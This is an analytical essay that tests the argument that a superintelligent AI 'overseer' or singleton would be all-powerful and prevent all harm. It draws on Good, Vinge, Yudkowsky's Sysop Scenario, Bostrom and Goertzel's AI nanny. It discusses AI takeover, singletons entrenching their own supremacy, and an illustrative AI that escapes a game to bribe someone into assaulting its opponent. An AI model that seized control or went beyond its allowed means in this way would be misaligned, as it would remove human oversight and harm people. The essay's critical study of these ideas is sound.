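# Would an AI after the singularity be all-powerful? The overseer argument, physical limits and the reach of forecasting

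## What do "singularity", "overseer" and "omnipotent" mean?

An artificial intelligence that keeps improving itself will become powerful enough to prevent all harm. Nobody has to work out how beforehand, because an AI that powerful will work it out itself.

That is how supporters would state the claim, which belongs to a wider body of thought about the *technological singularity*, or the Singularity. The Singularity is the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for existing models of the world. Many writers expect it to bring *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. An *overseer* is a superintelligence that also has enough control over the physical world to stop people and other AIs from doing harm. Intelligence alone doesn't provide this control, since a brilliant mind could still have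 no means of acting on the world.

An early picture of something close to an overseer appears in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) described futurists who imagine a superintelligent AI as an "operating system" for all the matter in a solar system. He called minds beyond the human level "almost unlimited power-in-potentia". He argued that technologies humans can already imagine, such as machines built molecule by molecule, give only a lower bound on what such a mind could do, and that nobody can state an upper bound. He did not write that no upper bound exists, and much of the dispute about overseers depends on the difference between these two claims.

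### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary in which Ulam recalled a conversation with his fellow mathematician about the ever faster progress of technology and the accompanying changes in human life. Ulam wrote that this acceleration gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. He was summarizing the conversation, not quoting it, so it is unclear which of the two men chose the word. The sentence is not about thinking machines, and it follows von Neumann's remark that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science.

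In 1951, Alan Turing judged that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and would at some stage take control, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas (Muehlhauser, 2012). The statistician I. J. Good (1962) proposed a mechanism. He supposed that engineers had built a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the cost, they could probably build one to match a baby, and for a little more, one to match a baby Newton. They could then teach the machine how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good thought science would then develop explosively.

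Three years later, Good (1965) tightened the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

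Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. By his own account, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and he published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. Most later writers cite his 1993 paper for a NASA symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defines the Singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality ...". Entities with greater than human intelligence would cause it, and they could be created in four ways: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after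 2030.

Vinge knew Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He also disagreed with Good about control, arguing that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. This is awkward for the overseer claim, which relies on Good's runaway growth in machine intelligence but also needs something like the docility he assumed.

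### Three meanings of one word

*What is a singularity?* (2014), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, complained that there were about seventeen definitions of the technological singularity. Most of them fall under Yudkowsky's (2007) three headings. *Accelerating change* is the view that advances in technology speed up further advances, so each period brings more change than the one before. In its strong version, the change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which make it predictable. An *intelligence explosion* is Good's process, in which machines design better machines. The *event horizon thesis* holds that humans cannot predict what follows the arrival of superintelligence. The Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, links accelerating change with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the intelligence explosion with Good, and the event horizon thesis with Vinge.

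Writers often conflate these meanings. For example, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, presents "the Singularity" simply as a later name for Good's explosion. But the meanings do not imply one another, and some of them conflict. Technology could accelerate for a century without any machine redesigning itself. Someone who extrapolates smooth curves into the far future cannot also hold that the future past a certain date is unknowable.

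The claim about an overseer rests on the intelligence explosion, the only one of the three theses that concerns how capable a machine becomes. The event horizon thesis works against the claim, because anyone who believes that nothing can be known about the world after superintelligence has no grounds for promising that that world will be free of harm.

The term "intelligence explosion" now covers several processes. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three versions. In the software version, AI-driven improvements to programs are enough for rapid and accelerating progress. The second version also needs AI-driven improvements in chip technology, and the "full-stack" version needs them in chip production as well. These steps take very different amounts of time, with training a new model the quickest and building a new chip factory the slowest. An overseer needs control over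 the physical world, but an explosion confined to software could produce a far cleverer system while factories, power stations and hospitals hardly changed.

### What mathematicians and physicists mean

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or stops behaving well. For example, 1/x grows without bound as x approaches 0. Mathematicians call this kind of singularity a pole, and they can easily remove it by multiplying the function by x, which preserves much of the information about the original function.

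Ulam's phrase, "essential singularity", is a technical term for a point that no such multiplication can repair. Backreaction's example is the function e^(−1/x) at x = 0. As x approaches 0 from the positive side, the function falls smoothly to 0, and so do its slope and all its higher derivatives. From the negative side, it goes to infinity. Someone who knew only the positive-side values at 0, all of them zero, could not tell that the curve rises again for positive x. If the phrase in the obituary was more than a figure of speech, it fits a breakdown of prediction better than infinite growth, and Backreaction reads it that way.

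Infinite growth is a separate idea. Some growth models contain a *finite-time singularity*, a specific date at which a quantity becomes infinite. Exponential growth has no such date, because the quantity stays finite however large it gets.

Physicists mostly treat a singularity as a sign of trouble in a theory. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the curvature of space and time becomes infinite at the centre of a black hole, and the equations cannot continue the path of anything falling in beyond that point. Few physicists think this describes what is there. In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, the astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017) compares the problem with early models of the atom, in which electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the sun. A quick calculation showed that such electrons would radiate away their energy and crash into the nucleus in far less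 than a second, with an infinitely strong attraction at the end. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, not that atoms were singularities, and over some decades they replaced it with quantum theory.

An *event horizon* is the boundary around a black hole from inside which nothing can return. Popular accounts say that we cannot see past the Singularity just as we cannot see past an event horizon. Backreaction objects most sharply to this comparison. There is no physical singularity at the horizon, and the laws of physics still give predictions there. A traveller would notice nothing special at the moment of crossing it. An observer who stays outside cannot see in because of his position, not because the laws fail.

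Vinge often gets the blame for the comparison, but neither "event horizon" nor "black hole" appears in his 1993 paper or in *Technological Singularity*, the slightly changed version that *Whole Earth Review* printed the same year. The paper describes "an opaque wall across the future", which he thought science-fiction writers had been the first to run into. The black hole comes from his *Omni* piece ten years earlier, where he called the coming transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". General relativity does fail at the centre, so the simile is defensible as a description of a model failing. His 1993 definition, which says that people must discard their models, is defensible too.

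The physics does not support inferring "infinite" from "singularity". Hut argues that when a calculation ends in division by zero, some new regularity is about to set in. He applies this to technology, where nobody can extrapolate an exponential trend beyond the range in which it holds. Backreaction's author similarly told a reader that a diverging theory of technological progress has left the range where it applies. She also allowed that prediction may become impossible in practice, since it is hard to see how anyone could forecast an AI's behaviour without something more powerful than the AI.

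### Four grades of power

People use "omnipotent", or "all-powerful", to mean at least four different things. To see how much they differ, suppose that an overseer sets out to prevent every death on Earth from now on.

*Strict omnipotence* is the ability to bring about anything logically possible, even if physical laws forbid it. An overseer with this power could save a man from a bomb that had already gone off beside him, with no equipment nearby and without using any energy. It could also keep everyone alive after the last star had burned out. But it could not bring about a contradiction, such as a world where nobody can die and yet each person can end their own life.

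An overseer that could do anything physical law allows, with unlimited materials, energy and time, might abolish ageing and disease. Both are processes in matter, and no known law requires a body to fail at eighty rather than at eight hundred. But every repair would still use energy and give off heat, and no rescue could begin before news of the danger arrived, because no signal travels faster than light. The end of the universe would also remain a problem. Even Vinge, a bold writer, made this reservation when he described the best outcome he could imagine as immortality, "or at least a lifetime as long as we can make the universe survive".

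*Physically bounded power* is the ability to bring about whatever physical law and the available resources allow. Those resources include the limited energy and machines that a real agent starts with, and the time it has for the task. An overseer that began work on Monday could not save most of the people due to die on Tuesday, even if it knew exactly how, because the clinics and devices it needed would not exist yet. One of Yudkowsky's examples is similar. He supposed that a mind able to work out how proteins fold could use that knowledge to get molecular machinery. However fast it thought, it would still have to wait out the minimum turnaround time of the commercial laboratories that make DNA to order and turn it into protein.

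An overseer of the weakest grade can do more than all humans together. It would prevent more deaths than all the world's doctors, engineers and police combined, but the definition doesn't specify how many more, so it might cut deaths by half or by nearly all. Vinge's daydream of a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities belongs in this grade, since a thousand is finite. So does what he called "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs perhaps a million times faster. He doubted that speed alone would take a mind very far, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight.

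Arguments for the Singularity, if they succeed, establish only the weakest grade of power. Good's machine surpasses every human being, and Yudkowsky's has an influence on the world "different in kind" from that of any group of humans. The claim that such a machine will prevent *every* death is much stronger. It requires either physically bounded power with very large resources or strict omnipotence, depending on how literally one takes "every" and how soon the claim has to be true. Being unable to name a limit to the machine's power does not show that no limit exists.

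### Two ways of ignoring the means

The second half of the claim, that nobody has to work out how, is ambiguous in a similar way. The *means* are the methods and intermediate steps that lead to an outcome. "The means do not matter" can mean that a forecaster need not know the method to predict the result, or that the overseer need not care which method it uses.

The task of preventing every death shows the difference. A forecaster might predict that deaths will cease without knowing whether new drugs, new organs or something unheard of will end them. Sound or not, this is only a prediction. An overseer that did not care about its means would treat curing every disease and keeping everyone permanently sedated in padded vaults as equally good answers, provided each brought the number of deaths to zero.

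A forecaster may even be unable to predict what an AI will do because the AI chooses carefully. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on, although both want fewer accidents. A perfectly friendly traffic controller would send the cars to whichever side kept accidents lowest. Its programmers would not need to know which side that was, but the controller would have to find out.

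He also discusses a sceptic's story in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and the AI converts the whole solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. He replies that everyone who hears the story knows at once that the AI has behaved badly, and that an AI which fully understood the judgement behind that reaction might not have to compromise between safety and results. Such an AI would care how it got the proof, but a forecast that predicted only the proof would be correct for both this AI and the one in the story.

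## How does the argument for an all-powerful AI overseer run?

The argument has seven premises, though its supporters rarely spell them all out. For each premise, the title in brackets names the section that tests it.

1. An AI that can improve its own design will go on improving until its abilities have no ceiling. (*Would self-improvement lead to unlimited ability?*)
2. Such an AI will develop technology that no physical obstacle can stop. (*Could advanced technology get round thermodynamics and other physical limits?*)
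3. If many independent superintelligences exist, one of them will sooner or later do terrible harm that the others cannot prevent. (This section)
4. A single superintelligence can take control and keep it, without breaking into factions or losing its goals. (This section)
5. A well-meaning AI in that position can foresee and prevent every harm. (*Could an overseer foresee and prevent every harm?*)
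6. People can know that it will succeed without knowing its methods. (*Can we predict what such an AI would achieve without knowing how?*, *Why do forecasters distrust predictions past a singularity?* and *How accurate have long-range forecasts been?*)
7. When power is unlimited, it makes no moral difference which methods the AI uses. (*Would unlimited power make the choice of means morally irrelevant?*)

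Conclusion: if the first superintelligence means well, it will become an overseer and harm will end, and nobody has to work out how beforehand.

The conclusion depends on the first superintelligence meaning well, which the argument gives no reason to expect. The danger of having many superintelligences is also a reason to want a single overseer, but it is not evidence that one will exist. A supporter who weakens the claim about the AI's power to fit physical law must also weaken the conclusion, to say that the overseer prevents a great deal of harm but perhaps not all of it.

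### The Sysop Scenario

The case for having one overseer comes mainly from *Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky described the Sysop Scenario. "Sysop" is short for "system operator", the person who runs a shared computer system. In the scenario, one superintelligent AI does that job for all the matter in the Solar System. It does whatever the inhabitants ask, including making them superintelligent, unless the request breaks its rules. A man could not have it kill his neighbour, give him more than his share of the Solar System's resources, or move his neighbour's mind into a computer against her will.

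Yudkowsky expected the process to start with one AI that had good goals and had passed well beyond the human level. It would develop nanotechnology, meaning machines built at the scale of molecules, by the fastest route available. Then it would build the Sysop or turn itself into one, and spread tiny machines across the Earth. Everyone alive could either stay on Earth or move into a computer with a six-billionth share of the Solar System. (The world had about six billion people at the time.)

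This was a prediction about what a benevolent AI would decide, and Yudkowsky insisted that its programmers should not decide the matter for it. He thought the AI would choose to become a Sysop because two problems arise when many superintelligences exist side by side. He wrote that his reason for expecting a Sysop would disappear if someone showed that neither problem was real or that a Sysop would not help. He also listed claims that would count against a Sysop, such as that nobody can trust any single entity with power. He regarded these as questions of fact, and thought that if the claims were true, a benevolent AI would set up many independent civilizations instead.

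### One aggressor among many

Yudkowsky developed both problems by criticizing Greg Egan's 1998 novel *Diaspora*. In it, most people have become software and live in "polises", computers perhaps a few metres across that each hold trillions of minds or more. The polises are at peace, and Yudkowsky complained that Egan never explains why being free, immortal and rich would make everyone peaceful, when one aggressor is enough to start a war.

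He then imagined that each AI to pass the human level in the twenty-first century founds its own polis, and he listed the AIs in order of arrival. Most are good, two are evil but keep to themselves, and the fifteenth is an evil aggressor that swallows everyone in the Solar System who is not already behind another superintelligence's defences. He compared this to turning over cards from a deck, where the ace of spades eventually comes up.

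If each new system has a probability *p* of being an aggressor, and the systems are independent, the chance of at least one aggressor among *n* systems is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Yudkowsky gave no value for *p*. If *p* were 5%, to take an illustrative value, the chance would pass one half with 14 systems and be above 99% with 100.

| Number of systems | *p* = 5% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
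| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 14 | 51% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

Careful engineering therefore only delays the problem if new systems keep arriving and the risk from each one stays the same. Elsewhere in the book, Yudkowsky guessed that humanity might come through safely with ten leading AI projects in competition, but not with a hundred. He was assuming computing power so plentiful that a project can win the race by skipping safety work.

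The formula assumes that AI systems are independent, which they probably would not be. Their builders read the same research, copy one another's methods and may start from the same software. If a hundred systems share one design, and that design has a 5% chance of producing aggressors, the chance of at least one aggressor is 5% rather than the 99% the formula gives, but if one system is an aggressor, all hundred are. With ten independent designs, each used in ten systems, the chance is 40%. Shared designs make an aggressor less likely to appear but leave fewer good systems to resist it if one does.

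The risk could also fall over time, as builders learn from mistakes and existing systems monitor new ones. If the first system carries a 5% risk and each later one half the risk of the one before, the chance of ever meeting an aggressor stays below 10%, however many systems arrive. So a large number of systems implies an aggressor "sooner or later" only if the risk per system stays above some fixed level or falls slowly enough.

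The argument also assumes that a single aggressor is enough to ruin everything. Yudkowsky pointed out that weapons had improved considerably more than defences during the twentieth century, and that no existing shield survives a direct hit from a nuclear bomb. But he admitted that either attack or defence could have the advantage at the limit of what technology can achieve. In his own story, the fifteenth AI takes whatever the first fourteen have not protected, rather than defeating them. Those fourteen would also have had a head start and could combine against a newcomer, and an AI willing to attack a weak neighbour might not attack when it faced fourteen strong ones.

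The case for a single overseer depends heavily on this assumption, because an overseer can go wrong too. Suppose it has the same 5% chance of turning out evil. If one aggressor among a hundred systems can destroy all the rest, a single overseer is far safer, with a 5% chance of catastrophe instead of 99%. But if each evil system can ruin only its own community, a hundredth of the world, the expected loss is 5% either way. A hundred systems would ruin about five communities on average, while a single overseer would have a 5% chance of ruining all of them and a 95% chance of ruining none.

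### A community that nobody can rescue

If defences always beat attacks, the aggressor can't harm anyone who has a good defence. Yudkowsky thought this would create a worse problem. The rulers of a polis might create trillions of conscious beings to torture them, and nobody outside could break in to stop it. He called such a place a "hell polis". A Sysop would prevent this, because every polis would run on the Sysop's own system, which would step in as soon as anyone tried to create a mind and abuse it.

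If attackers have the advantage, an aggressor can conquer its neighbours, and if defenders have it, outsiders can't stop a torturer. Yudkowsky concluded that a collection of independent superintelligences is a bad arrangement in either case.

The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, in which a defence is strong enough to keep out any one attacker but not a large alliance. Peaceful communities could then hold off an aggressor, and together they could break into a hell polis, without one AI in charge of everything. They would first have to detect the torture and agree to act, and human states have a poor record on both.

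### How much power did Yudkowsky claim?

Yudkowsky wrote that the Sysop would "obviate problems entirely". He also called its power "omnipotence", in a footnote arguing that such power need not make it intrusive. These passages, together with his remarks about almost unlimited power with no upper bound that anyone can state, can look like a claim of strict omnipotence.

Other passages rule that reading out. He hoped for the best of all possible worlds "consonant with the laws of physics" and with individual rights. He also wrote that no fundamental physical boundary would keep humanity as it is now, but that sentence is about whether people can change and doesn't claim that physical law can be broken. He described the machines that the Sysop spreads across the Earth as whatever turns out to be "the limit of technology", so he assumed that technology has a limit.

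The clearest evidence that Yudkowsky's Sysop would have physical limits is a long footnote about scarcity. People who live as software could copy themselves very quickly, and Yudkowsky worried that humanity might clone itself into poverty three subjective seconds after the Singularity. He suggested dividing the available mass among the people alive at the time. Anyone who wanted to create a new person would have to give that person a minimum amount of matter, energy and computing power, perhaps enough to last until the end of the universe. An AI that could make energy from nothing would not need such a rule. In the previous section's terms, the Sysop has physically bounded power with very large resources.

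People often extend the argument informally to claim that an AI after the Singularity could break or rewrite the laws of physics, but that claim should not be credited to him. He was also less sure of the scenario than some of his phrases suggest. He ended the discussion by saying that all of it might be as wrong as the best guesses anyone could have made a million years ago.

### Singletons and nannies

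A single ruling power is usually called a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. A friendly superintelligent machine could be a singleton. So could a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone follows because its followers reward one another. On a definition this broad, an alliance that reliably stopped aggressors and opened hell polises might also count.

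Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the growth of human organization from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies, and to the chance that one group will gain a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology. But he did not claim that a singleton would be good. A badly run country can lose people to more successful neighbours or learn from them, while a bad singleton would have no neighbours. The powers in his definition also protect the singleton itself, but an overseer would need to be able to prevent every harm as well as defeat every rival, and these are different abilities.

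In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a more limited and temporary overseer. It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with worldwide surveillance and a huge force of robots. It would work to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods, and would block any technology that threatened its ability to do so. It would also have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. Within 200 years, it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI.

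Goertzel extends the problem of the aggressor from AIs to people. He argued that nobody can realistically stop technology from advancing, and that as it advances, smaller and less capable groups can do more damage while governments find it harder to keep watch. He disliked the idea of a nanny, but compared it to government, as something unpleasant that human nature makes necessary. He also thought a permanent brake on technology undesirable, although his later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, considers a nanny that prevents the Singularity forever as well as one that only delays it. Either kind would be an overseer without runaway self-improvement, so this version of the argument doesn't need the first premise.

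Goertzel's plan depends on a nanny being much easier to build than a superintelligence that stays friendly while it redesigns itself. *Nanny AI*, an online reference entry, reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon doubted this, suggesting that making a nanny safe would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel's own list of goals supports their view. The nanny must avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance, which would require it to understand human judgement very well. He also conceded that a nanny told to stay open to correction might misunderstand that instruction too.

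People still discuss the idea. A contributor to *AI 161 Part 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagined a single superintelligence that enforces hard limits, especially against building rivals, and leaves people a lot of freedom within them. The contributor hesitated to say that humans would remain in control under this arrangement.

### How Yudkowsky's view changed

Yudkowsky met resistance early. In *The Sysop and the Cassandra*, a writer using the name Axio recalls hearing him present the Sysop to an audience of five around 2001. The audience enjoyed the talk but objected that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, even if it runs on silicon. This account relies on Axio's memory alone, more than twenty years after the talk.

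Yudkowsky (2004) revised the plan himself in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agreed. He described its work as emergency first aid and hoped it would give humanity time to grow up, but not a permanent home. He wrote twice that the system "is not a god", though he added the second time that it could tear a god apart like tinfoil. So he changed his mind less about how powerful the AI would be than about what it should do with its power.

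He had also become less sure of his principles. He used to rule out even the smallest interference with a person without their consent, but now he thought a world with no such interference might lose much of what makes people human.

The new plan also weakened his second reason for wanting an overseer, because an overseer of this kind might permit the torture of created minds that the Sysop was supposed to prevent. Yudkowsky considered a case in which only a fifth of humanity cares about being kind. The selfish majority might then approve a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since the rule would not hurt anyone who voted on it. He called this "a real possibility" but still refused to write a ban into the system, because he did not trust any programmer, including himself, to choose rules for everyone for ever. Programmers could appoint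 a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted result and switch the AI off if it was terrible.

He later took nearly the opposite position. A 2023 essay in Palladium magazine dates the change to about 2003, when he concluded that self-improving AI would probably lead to extinction, not utopia. Axio describes him today as a campaigner for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. He still believes such an AI would be immensely powerful, which is why he now wants nobody to build one.

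### Could a single ruler stay single?

The same Palladium essay attacks the fourth premise. Its author argues that no agent can keep both its values and its unity while it rules the world, because values depend on a picture of the world, and a ruler that changes the world makes its own picture out of date. The essay's example is the American idea of liberty, which was clear in the eighteenth century but, the author thinks, has since become ambiguous because of its own success.

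The assumption that the AI would stay united is weak for a different reason. A large AI must divide its work among parts, just as a state has an army, a treasury and a secret service. Even if all the parts agree about ultimate values, they need the same resources and will compete for them. States hold together partly because they face enemies, and an all-powerful AI would have none. The author expects the AI's data centres to end up in conflict with one another.

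Yudkowsky's research institute spent years looking for a mathematical design that would provably avoid these failures. According to the author, the researchers gave up after running into results such as Kurt Gödel's proof that no consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. An AI trying to prove that its successor would reason soundly by the same rules would face a similar barrier.

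Bostrom and Goertzel had already given partial replies. Bostrom held that a singleton can contain many different agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does. He also thought that a singleton might remain stable forever if surveillance and other security technology let it stop every internal challenge. Goertzel saw no reason for an AI to drift from its goals. He argued that power's tendency to corrupt is a fact about human psychology and does not apply to every intelligent system.

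The mathematical part of the case against a singleton is weaker than it looks. Gödel's theorem limits what a system can prove about itself, but a system can work reliably without such a proof, as ordinary computers do. The essay claims only that the theorems are suggestive. The comparison with states also has limits, because no government can copy its officials or read their minds.

None of this shows that a singleton would last, however. Yudkowsky's card deck relies on risks adding up among rival AIs, and an overseer's risks add up over time in the same way. Suppose an overseer has a 1% chance each year of splitting up or losing its goals, independently of other years. Over the 200 years Goertzel had in mind, its chance of failing at least once is 87%. At 0.1% a year, it is 18%. An overseer that must prevent all harm for ever will eventually fail unless its yearly risk keeps shrinking towards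 zero.

The essay offers little comfort to people who hope for a safe future. Its author predicts endless struggle among superhuman powers and writes that advanced AI, if it works, will cause human extinction. The essay's argument rules out the proposed remedy, an all-powerful overseer, but leaves the danger of many superintelligences in place.

### The pull of the "god scenario"

The argument can preoccupy people who do not think its conclusion likely. Wulfsohn (2018), in *The tyranny of the god scenario*, described his own case on the website of AI Impacts, a research project he had worked for. He used "god scenario" to mean the sudden arrival, within a few decades, of a superintelligent machine with complete power over humanity, which would lead to salvation, extinction or something worse. If asked, he would have put its probability at "much less than 50%", but it still dominated his thinking,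 and his mind drifted back to it when he tried to consider other futures.

He attributed the attraction to causes unrelated to evidence. He enjoyed science fiction and valued intelligence highly, and the idea of something so much cleverer than any human both frightened and thrilled him. He had first read about it in a very well-written blog post. His profession had also trained him to worry about unlikely disasters. The attraction weakened when he worked on other scenarios in detail, as part of his research on AI safety as a global public good.

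Wulfsohn's account is one man's introspection and cannot show whether the scenario is true. He found an overseer easy to imagine but thought it improbable, which suggests caution about treating the number of people who can easily imagine one as evidence that it is likely. He still regarded the scenario as a real possibility that people should prepare for. In the comments below the essay, he wrote that he thought the most likely outcome was that humans would keep control of AI, several world powers would gain advanced systems at about the same time, and existing institutions would largely survive along with all their problems.

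## Can we predict what such an AI would achieve without knowing how?

Supporters of the overseer argument have a good reason for setting aside how the AI would achieve its results. People often predict a result correctly without knowing how someone will bring it about, and such predictions are more reliable when that person is more skilled.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, gives the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose friend drives him to the airport. The visitor cannot tell which way the friend will go at each junction, yet he is sure that they will reach the airport. He would be just as sure if the friend lived across town and took completely different roads. Astronomers predict the planets' movements from their present positions, but the visitor doesn't need to know where the journey starts. He only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight,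 plans well enough to get him there and knows the city.

A second example is a chess game between the champion Garry Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is a poor player, so in any position he would guess the move that looks best to him, whichever man was playing. His belief that Kasparov is stronger does not change those guesses, but it does lead him to predict that Kasparov is more likely to win than to draw or lose, and the result can prove him wrong.

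One reader objected that nobody can predict a pinball's path either, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and gravity isn't intelligent. Another replied that someone who knew the probability of every bounce could work out that the ball will fall, but someone who knew the probability of each of Kasparov's moves would also have to know that he is trying to win in order to predict that he will.

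A third reader compared Kasparov and the driver to a thermostat. A thermostat set to 20°C will keep the room at that temperature, although nobody can say when the heating will switch on. He didn't find this mysterious, because a thermostat selects its actions to produce the result. But it can't keep a room at 20°C in a blizzard if the heater is too weak.

### Vingean uncertainty

*Vingean uncertainty* means being unsure what a smarter agent will do but confident of the result it will reach. The name comes from Vinge, who tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told Vinge that no one could write that story.

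Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, illustrates the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would choose ones that led towards a win.

The entry also shows that the same predictions about moves can go with different predictions about who will win. Suppose an amateur playing Deep Blue writes down a probability for each move it might make. If he has no idea and there are 20 legal moves, he can give each one 5%. Another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with the probabilities he wrote down. His predictions about the next move are the same for both programs, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, that is bad news for him, because the program rated it above the move he thought best, whereas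 such a move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* holds that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Its argument is that anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. A reader pointed out that a person could, in theory, work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper, but agreed that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. The principle allows for this possibility because it concerns prediction without a machine's help.

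*Cognitive uncontainability* is a broader idea. Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot say precisely what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, but not in the wider world, because the novice knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. In the strong form, the agent also knows facts that people lack, and they would not recognize its plan as good even if they saw it. People in the eleventh century could have understood cooling a house with river water, but they would not have recognized from a sketch that an air conditioner could do the same.

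Greater intelligence is the usual cause of uncontainability but not the only one. Yudkowsky notes that a program less competent than a human can still surprise people if it searches among strategies they rarely consider. Such a program may be unpredictable and still lose every game, so being unable to foresee an AI's methods is no reason to expect it to succeed. If people cannot list what an AI could do, they also cannot know that it could prevent all harm.

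### When the inference works

We can predict that an agent will succeed only if we know its goal, the goal is attainable, its advantage extends to the task, and no equally capable agent opposes it.

Yudkowsky could predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knew what Kasparov was aiming for. If someone had bribed Kasparov to lose, the same skill would have made a loss more certain. Supporters of an overseer assume it has good intentions, and "no harm" is also a much vaguer goal than checkmate.

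Tic-tac-toe shows why the goal must be attainable. Even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy, so extra intelligence makes no difference. Yudkowsky describes an exception, in which an AI turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the Internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its human opponent. This works because the game takes place inside a larger world, which offers other ways to win. Nobody knows of a larger world outside the laws of physics that would let an AI get around them in the same way.

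Skill in one domain may not carry over to another. Kasparov's skill at chess is no reason to trust him to find the airport in a strange city. Even within chess, an engine can be far stronger than every human and still have blind spots. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts the rating of the leading engine, Stockfish, at 3700, more than 800 points above the human record, but argues that the engine does not understand every position better than every human. The essay concludes that an AI could win a fight for control of the future without being better at everything. That may be true of winning a fight, but an overseer that must prevent *every* harm must have no blind spots.

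We can also be less confident that an agent will win when its opponent is equally strong. Deep Blue needed a rematch to beat Kasparov. The Spectator Australia describes a game in which Stockfish rated a position as an almost certain win for White, although a rival engine, Leela Chess Zero, had found a beautiful resource. The overseer argument assumes that there could be many superintelligences, each able to resist the others. Until one of them has control, we cannot predict which will win just from knowing that they are all brilliant.

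The examples also rely on past performance. The reader who brought up the thermostat admitted that people know almost nothing about how Kasparov wins, but said his record shows that he can. No AI has a record of preventing all harm, even in one town, so a forecaster has to estimate separately whether the task can be done and whether the AI would find out how.

### Why intelligence cannot raise the forecast above a ceiling

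Those two estimates combine in a simple formula:

P(success) = P(the feat is feasible) × P(the AI finds a way, given that it is feasible)

A feat is feasible here if some course of action open to the AI, given the resources and time it starts with, would achieve it. That course of action can include finding more resources. Greater intelligence can raise the AI's probability of finding such a course, up to 100%, if one exists, but it cannot create one where none exists.

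| Chance that the feat is feasible | AI has a 10% chance of finding a way | AI has a 90% chance | AI is certain to find a way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 81% | 90% |
| 50% | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1% |

Greater intelligence makes an AI more likely to achieve a feat only if the feat is physically possible. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it is. If a team of engineers would find a way 10% of the time when one exists, their chance of success is 0.1%. An AI that always finds a way when one exists would raise the chance to 1%, and no amount of further intelligence would raise it above that.

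The maximum chance of success falls further when a plan needs several feats. Suppose that preventing all harm requires ten separate achievements, each with an independent 90% chance of being feasible. The probability that all ten are feasible is about 35%, so even a perfect AI would have at most a 35% chance of succeeding.

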